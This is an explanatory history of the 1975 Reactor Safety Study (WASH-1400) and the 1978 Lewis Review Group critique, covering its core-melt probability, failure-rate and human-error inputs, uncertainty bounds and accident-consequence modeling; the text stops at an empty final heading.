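# The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) and the Lewis Committee Review: Judging a Calculated Probability of Catastrophe

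## What the Reactor Safety Study set out to do and what it reported

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power plants. Such an assessment uses the failure rates of parts and people to calculate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. The study is also known by its report number, WASH-1400, and by the name of its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known result is an estimate that the chance of a core melt, the melting of a reactor's fuel after cooling fails, is about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In 1978 a seven-member Risk Assessment Review Group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but found its margins of error far too narrow,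 and could not decide whether the estimate was too high or too low.

### How a reactor core can melt

A nuclear plant makes steam to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. In a typical American plant of the 1970s, about 100 tons of uranium sat in thin metal rods some 12 feet long, inside a steel vessel full of water. The water cooled the fuel and kept the chain reaction going. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive, and about 98 percent of that radioactivity stays in the fuel as long as the fuel stays cool. Large amounts would escape only if the fuel melted, at around 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The danger to the public therefore depends on how the fuel might overheat and what would happen next.

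Driving control rods into the core can stop the chain reaction quickly, a procedure engineers call a scram. The reactor is still dangerous afterward because the fission fragments in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. In a reactor that has run for a month or more, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the earlier power at the moment of shutdown. For a large plant of the period, which produced some 3,200 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts. The decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, and some system has to carry it away throughout.

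The Study distinguishes two broad ways cooling could fail. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, pump or valve breaks, and water at 50 to 100 times the pressure of a car tire flashes into steam and blows out. The break might be half an inch wide, or it might sever a main pipe three feet across. Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but decay heat would still melt the fuel unless the emergency core cooling system, a set of spare pumps, pipes and water supplies, delivered water in time.

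The other path starts with a transient, any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of power from the grid. Plants had about ten transients a year, a few of them planned, and these normally ended in an uneventful shutdown. A transient becomes dangerous if every system for removing decay heat fails, so that the remaining water boils away, or if the scram fails and the core keeps producing more heat than the cooling systems can remove.

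All of this sits inside the containment, an essentially leaktight building with sprays, pools or filters that trap radioactive material. Early power reactors had about a tenth of the power of the 1970s plants, and engineers expected their containments to hold even if the core melted. They could not expect that of the larger plants, where a molten core would probably melt through the concrete floor within half a day to a day, or gas and steam might burst the building sooner. Soil would trap most of what escaped downward, but a burst building could release far more into the air. A core melt and a public disaster therefore have different probabilities, and much confusion about the 1-in-20,000 figure comes from treating them as the same event.

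### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a probability

The argument for reactor safety changed as reactors grew larger. In 1966 experts reviewing two large plants, one in Illinois and one in New York, recognized that a melted core might breach the containment. Wellock (2021), the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the episode a revolution in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Before it, engineers could say that the containment would protect the public in even the worst accident. Afterward, as Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory later explained, they had to concede that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too improbable to count against reactors. To make that argument, they needed an estimate of the probability, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the government's civilian nuclear program, had none that it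 trusted.

The AEC had a worst-case estimate from WASH-740, a report that Brookhaven National Laboratory produced for Congress in 1957. Congress was then preparing the Price-Anderson Act, a law to provide government indemnity for reactor accidents, and legislators wanted an upper limit on the damage. Brookhaven estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property losses if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both emergency cooling and containment failed. The AEC's only estimate of the likelihood of such an event came from a poll of experts, which suggested about one in a million per reactor-year. The agency added that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, some of the experts refused to name a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be known.

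In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update. Reactors had grown, and the worst case had grown with them, to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC tried to soften this result by estimating the probability of a major accident. One estimate, based on very limited operating data, could show only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation. As Wellock points out, that would permit two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate combined judgment with failure data and gave a range from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in 10 million billion. A range spanning a factor of 100 million carries almost no information, and the regulatory staff judged the estimates useless. The AEC did not publish the update.

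The AEC soon came under pressure to do more. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update; the agency refused but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than expert judgment to support the claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider. Hearings on emergency core cooling opened in January 1972, and opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. Much of this distrust arose because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's short online history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the report's later troubles to the agency's promotional role.

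The people who commissioned the work wanted different things from it. Wellock's account draws on a notebook kept by Tom Murley, an AEC staff member who attended the meetings. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, hoped the new study would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, a commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, feared it would do the reverse, and joked that he would oppose it if it showed a single death. Saul Levine, an AEC official who had urged the Joint Committee to request such a study, thought regulators could use it to settle stubborn technical disputes, such as how often a scram might fail. Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who interviewed Rasmussen in March 1972, had a more basic worry: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

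### The team, the estimate and its stated margin

In its written instructions of August 1972, the AEC asked only for "some meaningful conclusions" about accident risk and conceded that the results would be imprecise in places. As the team grew more confident, it widened its aims. It resolved to calculate both the probabilities and the consequences of accidents, to develop the methods for doing so, and to provide an independent check on the safety practices of industry and government. It also set out to make realistic estimates where earlier work had made conservative ones, which in safety engineering means estimates that err on the side of overstating the danger. A conservative estimate may be badly wrong, but its user knows in which direction. Because a realistic estimate could be wrong in either direction, its value depends on how well the analysts know their own uncertainty.

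Work on the Study began in the summer of 1972 and took three years. Rasmussen directed it as a consultant and reported directly to the commissioners, outside the AEC's regulatory and operating branches. Levine ran it from day to day as staff director. By the Study's own account, it involved 60 people plus consultants, took 70 man-years and cost about $4 million. About ten of the participants were AEC employees. The rest came from universities, national laboratories and private firms, including Boeing, which contributed experience in fault-tree analysis. The arrangement gave Rasmussen real freedom, though the AEC funded the Study and most of the central team worked at AEC headquarters.

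A draft came out for comment in August 1974 and drew about 90 letters. Congress abolished the AEC, the Study's sponsor, because its duties to promote and regulate nuclear power conflicted. The new NRC took over regulation and the Study on January 19, 1975, and the final version appeared that October.

Reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, too short a record to estimate the chance of one directly. The record is consistent with a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, twenty times higher, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would be about 82 percent. Rasmussen's team therefore calculated the chance of a melt from the ways a plant's systems could fail, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows every combination of safety systems working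 or failing after it. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees, and each path that ends in melted fuel then has its own probability.

Adding up those paths gave about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC expected about 100 reactors to be running by 1980, and for a fleet of that size the arithmetic is

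100 × 1/20,000 = 1/200 per year.

The exact chance of at least one melt in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100, or 0.00499, which differs from 1/200 by a quarter of one percent, so the simple multiplication adds little error. Applying one figure to all 100 plants is a bigger assumption, because the team had analyzed only two in detail, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2. Surry 1 is a pressurized water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling. Peach Bottom 2 is a boiling water reactor, in which that water turns to steam.

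The team expected the extrapolation to overstate the danger because designers of later plants had worked to stricter requirements, and it advised against applying the result beyond 100 reactors or about five years. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed to evidence that it could understate the danger, since both plants had better protection than many others against a failed scram.

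Notes to the charts in the Executive Summary, the short, separately bound part of the Study for the public, give the probabilities of nuclear accidents an error factor of 5. Multiplying and dividing a central estimate by its error factor gives its upper and lower bounds. For the core-melt figure, the range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40 per year for 100 reactors. At the upper bound, the country should expect a core melt within a few decades.

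The study gave its sponsors a result that surprised them as well as results they could welcome, which counts against the suspicion that the team had written the answer in advance. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen won the AEC's full approval with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of one in a million. The 1974 draft put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 17,000. The two figures measure different things, since the team had concluded that most core melts would harm few people or none. Even so, Wellock describes the second as a revelation to an agency long used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Sponsors could welcome the estimates of harm, and the Executive Summary led with them, in charts that compared reactors with air crashes, earthquakes and other hazards.

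### Udall's complaint and the Review Group

Those charts and the prose around them reached far more readers than the technical volumes did. They troubled Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC. Udall held hearings on the Study in June 1976, and the staff of his energy subcommittee followed with a critical report in January 1977. That March he asked the NRC to convene a group, including outsiders and known critics, to write a new summary. He later explained that the existing one had created "a misleading impression concerning the certainty and comprehensiveness of the Study's conclusions."

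The NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, declined to have the summary rewritten. He replied that it expressed its authors' views and that a second version by other people would not change what those views had been. He offered instead an independent review of the published criticisms and of the method. Udall accepted, on condition that the reviewers state plainly how accurate the Study was and what its limits were. Lewis, whom the NRC recruited to chair the review, thought the summary defective but considered rewriting it futile. The reviewers now had to examine the calculation as well as its presentation, which made the review much more searching than the one Udall had first requested.

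The Commission approved the membership on June 30, 1977. Lewis taught physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and had led an American Physical Society study of reactor safety in 1975. Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton had also served on that study, and von Hippel's criticism of the Rasmussen report had circulated widely. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had directed reactor safety research for the AEC and then for the NRC. Walter Loewenstein came from the Electric Power Research Institute, William Rowe from the Environmental Protection Agency, and Fredrik Zachariasen from the physics department of the California Institute of Technology.

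The NRC wanted the panel to include past critics, past defenders and people with no declared position. Lewis defended this mix in a May 1978 letter to the NRC's next chairman. He wrote that the panel was meant to be balanced and credible as a whole, without each member having to be neutral on every issue. He added that a rule against prior involvement would have excluded most of the people who understood the subject.

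The group's independence had weaknesses. Levine, who had been the Study's staff director and was by then the NRC's director of research, had approached Lewis about chairing the group and helped him draft its charter and list of members. Budnitz accepted a post as Levine's deputy during the review, and Lewis kept him in the group. The findings were severe, which suggests that neither connection softened them much.

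After a year of testimony and twelve meetings, Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978 that the event-tree and fault-tree method was sound and an important advance on earlier approaches, and that the NRC should use it more widely where there was enough data. They could not determine whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, for reasons including sparse data and faulty statistics, but could not say by how much. They also judged that the Executive Summary described the report poorly, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

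Von Hippel qualified the praise. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. By 1978, large commercial plants had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. That record alone rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 200 times lower, and the public had to rely on the calculation for that entire difference.

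## Turning data and judgment into a probability with error bounds

The Study needed a number for every part and human action in its event trees and fault trees to calculate a probability, but it had little direct evidence for many of them. It therefore gave each input a range instead of a single value and carried the ranges through to the final result. The error factor of 5 on the core-melt estimate is only as reliable as those ranges, and the Review Group's most serious statistical criticisms concern what the ranges left out.

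### Failure rates for equipment

The team expressed most equipment failures in one of two ways. A backup pump, which stands idle until an emergency, has a probability of failing each time it is needed. A pipe or a running motor has a failure rate per hour. The team also counted the time that equipment is out of service for tests and repairs, since a pump under repair cannot cool the reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) lists its sources as military and NASA records, handbooks, general industrial experience and reports from nuclear plants. The plants were the most relevant source, but they had kept their records with little thought for statistics. In 1972 operators reported about 700 failures and anomalies. The team excluded plants that had not operated all year and events unrelated to safety equipment, which left 303 failures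 at 17 plants, about a third of them valve failures.

Emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems when the grid fails, show how the team turned such counts into probabilities. The 17 plants had about 51 generators among them, and operators tested each one roughly monthly. The team counted 21 failures in the year, so the chance of failure per test was

21 / (51 × 12) = 0.034.

The Reactor Safety Study rounded its estimate of the probability that a diesel would fail to 3 in 100. Diesels fail often enough for a year's records to give a usable estimate. Large pipes fail too rarely for that, so for parts like these the team relied much more on data from other industries and on its own judgment.

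For each type of part, the team plotted the values it had found, decided how much weight each deserved and chose a range that covered about 90 percent of them. The values typically varied between sources by a factor of 10 to 100, so most ranges were about that wide. The team then rounded the ends of each range to the nearest half power of ten, which leaves only figures such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. This rounding can change a value by a factor of almost 1.8, which the team accepted because it wanted results accurate only to about a factor of ten.

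The table gives some of the resulting inputs. The true value is equally likely to lie above or below the median.

| Equipment and failure | Median | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generator fails to start | 3 in 100 per attempt | 3 |
| Pump fails to start | 1 in 1,000 per attempt | 3 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close | 1 in 1,000 per attempt | 3 |
| Pump inside the containment stops running during a severe accident | 1 in 1,000 per hour | 10 |
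| Valve ruptures | 1 in 100 million per hour | 10 |
| Section of pipe more than 3 inches wide ruptures or plugs | 1 in 10 billion per hour | 30 |

The last row shows how little the team knew about some parts. A section is the length of pipe between two valves, pumps or similar interruptions, usually 10 to 100 feet. At the median rate, a single section would fail once in about 1.1 million years of service, and the range runs from about once in 40,000 years to once in 40 million.

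Lewis and colleagues accepted the use of data from other industries. They thought a larger body of mixed experience was better than a tiny body of purely nuclear experience, and the best anyone could have done. They were less comfortable with applying data from ordinary service to accident conditions. A pump's record in a chemical plant is weak evidence of how it will run in a building full of hot, radioactive steam. For pumps inside the containment, the WASH-1400 team relied on a limited series of qualification tests and on experience from test reactors that ran at very high temperatures.

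The team compared its ranges with the 1972 plant records and found no contradiction. This was a weak test because, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appendix, plant experience, where it existed, was also the main basis for setting the ranges.

### Error rates for people

Nobody had compiled statistics on human error in nuclear plants. The team got numbers from the British and Danish atomic energy authorities and from Imperial Chemical Industries, but most of these were the judgments of technical staff. It also used error rates that analysts at Sandia Laboratories had collected from weapons production, maintenance and testing. Sandia also supplied the method, in which an analyst splits a task into small steps, assigns each a probability of error and combines the probabilities, allowing for the chance that one mistake makes the next more likely.

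Some of the evidence closely matched reactor work. In British experience, workers left large hand-operated valves in the wrong position after about 1 in 100 non-routine operations when they could tell the position only by looking at the valve itself. The team used that figure unchanged.

The Reactor Safety Study had no data on how operators behave in the control room after a major pipe break, because no large loss-of-coolant accident had ever happened, so it drew on studies of people in other kinds of danger. In one, bomber crews who had survived in-flight emergencies reported what they had done, and 16 percent of their critical actions had either made matters worse or failed to help. In another, the US Army convinced recruits that mortar shells were falling closer and closer to their posts. As many as a third fled instead of carrying out the task that would have stopped the shelling.

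The Reactor Safety Study used an average error rate of 0.2 to 0.3 for plant staff under extreme stress, which the team considered pessimistic. It assumed that the general error rate after a large pipe break would fall from 0.9 at five minutes to 0.1 at half an hour and 0.01 after several hours. For the first minute, operators would probably do nothing because they would not believe their instruments. Under one theory, when operators had little time to correct a fault, each failed attempt doubled the chance of error on the next, so an error rate of 0.2 on the first attempt would reach 1 by the fourth.

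Two specialists estimated the error rates separately and agreed to the nearest power of ten every time. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, since both worked from the same thin evidence. They used no error rate below 1 in 100,000, reasoning that people in their field had seen too many "impossible" mistakes.

No member of the Review Group was an expert on human error, and the group was surprised that so few critics had commented on the Study's treatment of it. The specialists it consulted thought the estimates were well done, given the data, but no one had reviewed them in depth. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether this part of the work was as accurate as the Study claimed to be overall. Swain and Guttmann (1980) later expanded the approach into a general guide for analysts, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

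### The log-normal distribution, its median and its mean

A range has to become a probability distribution before a computer can sample from it. The team used the log-normal distribution almost everywhere. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, which makes the quantity as likely to be more than five times its median as less than one-fifth of it. This suits failure rates, which analysts often know only to within some multiple. The distribution is also convenient because two points determine the whole curve. The team used the ends of each range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 5 percent chance that it is above.

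The mean of a log-normal distribution is always higher than its median. For example, one-fifth and 5 each differ from 1 by a factor of five, but their average is 2.6 because 5 is much further above 1 than one-fifth is below it. In the Study's figures, a test put a pump out of action for between 15 minutes and 4 hours, which gives a median of 1 hour and a mean of 1.4 hours. With one test a month, the pump would be unavailable for about 0.2 percent of the time, twice its chance of failing to start, unless the plant could return it to service automatically in an emergency.

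The gap between mean and median grows quickly as the range widens. If the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles and EF stands for the error factor, then

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645 and mean / median = exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The next table applies this to the core-melt estimate, keeping its median at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and changing only the error factor.

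| Error factor | Range per reactor-year | Mean divided by median | Mean per reactor-year | Expected melts per century, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,400 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 | 4.2 |

The expected number of accidents depends on the mean. Multiplying the median of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year by 100 reactors and 100 years gives an expected half a core melt per century. With an error factor of 30, the correct answer would be more than eight times that, although the median would still be 1 in 20,000.

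Critics attacked the Study for reporting medians. Some readers mistook them for means and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. Lewis and colleagues thought this should never have become a major issue. They treated the confusion as a fault of presentation, because anyone who knows the median, the error factor and the type of distribution can work out the mean. That seems fair at an error factor of 5, where the mean is only 1.6 times the median. But they also believed that 5 was too small, and the choice of median over mean matters more as the range widens.

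### Combining the ranges

The team combined its inputs by random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks a random value from each input's distribution, uses those values to calculate a result from the trees, and records it. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution from which the analyst reads a median and bounds.

Inputs uncertain by factors of 3, 10 and even 30 can produce a total uncertain by a factor of only 5, partly because errors offset one another in a sum. Suppose ten accident sequences contribute equally to the chance of a core melt, and each has an error factor of 10. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the total will have an error factor of only about 3. But if a single mistaken assumption affects all ten in the same way, the total will still have an error factor of 10.

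The same assumption matters when the calculation multiplies probabilities. Two backup pumps might each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start, with an error factor of 3. The chance that both fail independently then has a median of 1 in a million. Its error factor is about 4.7 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the pumps are of the same type and the team has misjudged that type, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, and the error factor is 9.

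The bounds from sampling therefore reflect only the uncertainties the analyst entered and the connections the analyst recognized between them. Running the program more times makes the bounds steadier, but it does not account for anything the analyst left out.

### Which objections carried the most weight

The Review Group heard many statistical complaints and considered the scarcity of data one of the most serious. In some cases the team had derived an entire distribution from a few points. Lewis and colleagues accepted that an analyst who has only a few points must use them, but the uncertainty is then large, and the analyst has to carry it through the whole calculation.

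The team had not always carried uncertainties through the calculation, and the reviewers gave three examples. One concerned the control rods of boiling water reactors, where taking the square root of the product of two bounds hid the uncertainty about how often several rods would fail at once. The others concerned some of the ways a containment might fail and the biological effects of radiation. Those two affect the estimates of harm more than the estimated probability of a core melt, whereas control rod failures directly affect whether the core melts.

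Extending the results from two reactors to 100 added another uncertainty that the team had not estimated. The team intended its input ranges to cover differences between plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appendix. Such a range can allow for pumps that are less reliable at one plant than at another, but not for a plant that lacks a piece of equipment altogether. The boiling water reactor in the Study had an automatic device that tripped the recirculation pumps if a scram failed, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt after such a failure by a factor of 10. Many other reactors had no such device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

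Using log-normal curves mattered much less. Some of the data did not look log-normal, and in some fits every data point lay on the same side of the curve. But Lewis and colleagues judged that none of the fits they had seen was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, or at most three. They criticized more harshly a procedure called smoothing, in which the team increased the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10 percent of the probabilities of the neighboring categories. They called it "plain wrong," though its numerical effect was small and it raised the estimated risk. They remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

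The reviewers largely accepted the Study's use of expert judgment. Without it, the team could not have reached any numerical conclusion, and experienced people can be good at estimating probabilities. The reviewers gave the example of horse racing, where the starting odds are only opinion but match the results remarkably well over time. Bettors, however, can correct themselves after seeing thousands of races, while nobody had seen a large reactor's pressure vessel burst. Lewis and colleagues cited this kind of failure as a case where judgment without any experience could lead to major errors, and they wanted extra caution wherever a result depended on such judgment. Otherwise, they asked the team to label its judgments as judgments and state their limits.

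The reviewers found that the Study often did not state whether a number was a measurement, an opinion or the output of a model. One example was the team's analysis of a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The last four working relief valves, which kept the reactor's pressure low, failed after five and a half hours. To estimate the chance that they would have failed sooner, when the danger was greater, the team assumed that failure was equally likely at every moment and would take five and a half hours on average. That gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. But the valves ran on compressed air and stopped because their shared tank was empty. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of gasoline has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

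Lewis and colleagues judged the factor of 5 too small but offered no replacement, saying they could not produce one in the time they had. This leaves the reader with no upper bound, which is a real gap, but an invented factor of 10 or 20 would have repeated the fault they were criticizing. The notes to the NRC's own charts give some support to their doubt about the 5. For the deadliest natural and man-made disasters on record, the notes list uncertainty factors of 1/20 and 5 on the probability, a wider range than the Study gave for nuclear accidents, which nobody had observed.

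### Why the reviewers could not say whether the estimate was high or low

Error bounds can be too narrow whether the estimate itself is about right, too high or too low. The reviewers found some errors that raised the estimate and others that lowered it, and they had no way to weigh them against each other.

The estimate was probably too high for two reasons. First, event trees give operators credit only for steps that an analyst has foreseen, but the staff at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor partly by improvising. Lewis and colleagues thought it quite likely that the Study had significantly underrated people's ability to control an accident, although they admitted that they had no numbers to support this view. Second, the reviewers found that the licensing habit of choosing cautious values for uncertain quantities had affected the whole Study, even though the team aimed to be realistic.

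Other problems made the estimate too low. The team might have missed important accident sequences, including some that begin with a human mistake, and the reviewers thought it had not dealt adequately with failures that disable several safeguards at once. They were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. The panel disagreed about how much the missing sequences could raise the risk. Some members reasoned that several hundred reactor-years of operation should by then have produced warning signs of any large omission, so the missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a nagging feeling that something would turn up.

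The reviewers knew whether each error raised or lowered the estimate, but not by how much. If the omissions had made the estimate ten times too low and the caution had made it twice too high, the true probability would be five times the Study's figure. With the sizes reversed, it would be a fifth of that figure. Both cases fit everything the Review Group had found. It declined to choose between them because the evidence could not settle the question for either the Study's defenders or its critics.

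### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research body, had published two reviews of the Study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written for EPRI by the firm Science Applications, compared them with the Review Group's findings. It found that the two sides agreed on most issues but differed on the failure of scrams and on whether the Study's results were too high or too low. The Review Group had declined to say which, but the report concluded that the Study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. If the mean was instead too low, the report concluded, it was by a factor of less than 4.

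The factor of 13 could mean two things. The error bars run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and for the core-melt estimate the upper bound is 25 times the lower. If that ratio should have been 13 times larger, it would be 325, giving an error factor of about 18. If each bound should have been 13 times farther from the median, the error factor would be 65. The first reading seems more natural because it treats the two bounds as one interval. The factor cannot refer to the difference between the bounds, because an interval that wide would be mathematically incompatible with so low a mean.

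On both readings, the industry's analysis implied that the Study was far less precise than it had claimed, but not that reactors were more dangerous. Dividing the Study's mean of 1 in 12,400 by 12 gives about 1 in 150,000 per reactor-year. If the corrected distribution is also log-normal, its upper bound is about 1 in 39,000 with an error factor of 18 and about 1 in 57,000 with an error factor of 65. Both bounds are below the Study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000. Almost all the added uncertainty is therefore toward lower probabilities, whereas the Review Group had left open whether the Study's estimate was too high or too low.

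The utilities' interest in this result does not make it wrong, and EPRI maintained that its earlier reviews had covered the issues in more detail than the Review Group had. But anyone who says the mean is 12 times too high must estimate the errors in both directions, including those from operators' improvisation and from accidents no one has thought of. The Review Group, which included a member from EPRI, had spent a year on the question without finding a way to do that.

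The industry also did not settle on one view of the error bounds. By 1981 some of its analysts conceded that the Study's bounds might be understated, but disputed the Review Group's claim that they were "greatly" understated. The word "greatly" was fair if the bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13, on either reading.

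## Calculating the harm and presenting it to the public

A core melt harms the public only if radioactive material escapes from the plant and reaches people. The number of people harmed depends on how much escapes, where the wind carries it and how many people live there. The Study calculated this with a separate consequence model, and the Executive Summary based most of its comparisons on the results. The probability of each accident in those results is proportional to the core-melt probability. If the core-melt probability is ten times too low, every accident in the charts is ten times more likely than shown, but would kill the same number of people.

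### From a damaged reactor to a dose

The team first sorted accidents into release categories by how much radioactive material would escape, when it would start to escape and how high above the ground it would be released. A computer program calculated how 54 radioactive substances would move through the containment and subtracted what sprays, filters and surfaces would trap.

In one severe release category for a pressurized water reactor, 70 percent of the core's iodine and half of its cesium escape, starting two and a half hours into the accident. In another category, the core melts through the floor while the rest of the containment holds, and only about 0.002 percent of the iodine and 0.001 percent of the cesium reach the air. The Study put the chance of the severe release at 8 in a million per reactor-year and that of the small one at 40 in a million.

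Boiling water reactors have smaller containments than pressurized water reactors, and gas from a molten core would probably burst them. The Study calculated that boiling water reactor cores were less likely to melt, but that a melt would usually release more radioactive material. The results for the two types differed by less than the uncertainty in the calculation, so the Study averaged them, giving double weight to pressurized water reactors because there were about twice as many.

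The team took ninety weather samples from a year of hourly records at six sites that represented the locations of the first 100 large plants. It spread the samples evenly over the seasons and between day and night. It then used the Gaussian plume, a standard model of how pollution spreads downwind, to calculate the concentration in the air and on the ground at each distance. Stable air keeps a cloud concentrated, turbulence dilutes it, and rain washes material out of it. The model followed changes in wind speed and stability but not in wind direction, so its cloud always traveled in a straight line. The team thought this made the results cautious, but it considered all such models particularly uncertain far from the source.

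The team used census data to estimate the number of people at each distance in 16 wedge-shaped sectors around each of 68 reactor sites. It grouped the reactors by weather region and averaged sectors with similar populations, but kept the three most crowded sectors in each group separate so that averaging would not hide them. In the model, the wind was equally likely to blow in each of the 16 directions. For a group of 17 reactors, about the average size, the chance that a release would cross one particular crowded sector was 1 in 16 × 17, or 1 in 272.

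The model assumed that people living downwind within about 25 miles of the reactor would evacuate. The team based the evacuees' movements on records of evacuations in the United States, none of which involved a nuclear accident. For everyone exposed, the model added up the radiation from the passing cloud, contaminated ground, contaminated food, and material breathed in as the cloud passed or after wind stirred it up again.

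The probability of each combination is

P(release) × P(weather) × P(population).

The computer worked through 140,000 combinations. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if they are independent, which they would not be if a storm damaged a plant. The team replied that violent winds would also dilute the cloud quickly, so the two effects would probably offset each other.

The largest accidents in the Study have such small probabilities because they require three conditions at once. They need the largest release, which follows somewhat less than 10 percent of core melts. They also need the worst weather, which occurs less than 10 percent of the time, and a wind toward one of the most crowded sectors, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. Multiplying these fractions shows that fewer than 1 core melt in 10,000 would meet all three conditions. With a core-melt probability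 of 1 in 20,000, the chance of such an accident is below 1 in 200 million per reactor-year, and the full calculation gave about 1 in a billion.

### Early deaths, latent deaths and contaminated land

The Study classified deaths within about a year of an accident as early. It assumed that a whole-body dose of 320 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) would kill 1 in 10,000 of the people exposed, 510 rads would kill half, and 750 rads would kill almost all. Doses this high occur only near the plant, and the team expected no early deaths beyond about 25 miles.

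Latent deaths come from cancers that appear years after exposure, and smaller doses spread over far more people can cause them. The team started from the National Academy of Sciences' 1972 BEIR report, which assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose. The team's health advisers unanimously regarded that assumption as an upper bound for small doses received slowly. Correcting for such doses roughly halved the estimate, but the team also calculated cancers organ by organ, which roughly doubled it again. The result was about 100 cancer deaths per million man-rem. A man-rem is one rem of dose to one person, so if a million people each received one rem, about 100 more of them would eventually die of cancer.

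The table gives the NRC's results for one reactor. The Study projected that latent deaths would occur at a roughly steady rate from the 10th to the 40th year after an accident, so the fourth column shows its yearly figure multiplied by 30.

| Chance per reactor-year of exceeding the values shown | Early deaths | Latent deaths per year | Latent deaths over 30 years | Property damage | Area people would have to leave |
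|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | under 1 | under 1 | under 30 | under $100 million | under 0.1 square miles |
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 170 | 5,100 | $900 million | 130 square miles |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | 13,800 | $3 billion | 250 square miles |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | 25,800 | $8 billion | 290 square miles |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | 45,000 | $14 billion | 290 square miles |

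Each kind of harm has its own probability curve, so a row does not describe a single accident. The accident that causes the most early deaths may not be the one that contaminates the most land.

The Study predicted more than 10 early deaths in only 1 of every 170 core melts, and more than 100 in only 1 of every 500. Large numbers of latent deaths were much more likely. At a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the curve for early deaths is below one death, while the curve for latent deaths implies about 5,100.

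The size of these areas depends partly on a choice about how much radiation people should accept. The team assumed that residents would have to leave if they would otherwise receive more than 25 rem over 30 years. Raising the limit to 50 rem would shrink the affected areas by a factor of 4 and add about 10 percent to the latent cancers. Lowering it to 10 rem would make the areas 2.5 times larger and cut the cancers by about 10 percent. Beyond the area people would have to leave, a larger area of up to 3,200 square miles would need decontamination. The property figures include relocation, cleanup and lost crops, but exclude damage to the plant and the cost of replacing its electricity.

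### What readers of the Executive Summary saw

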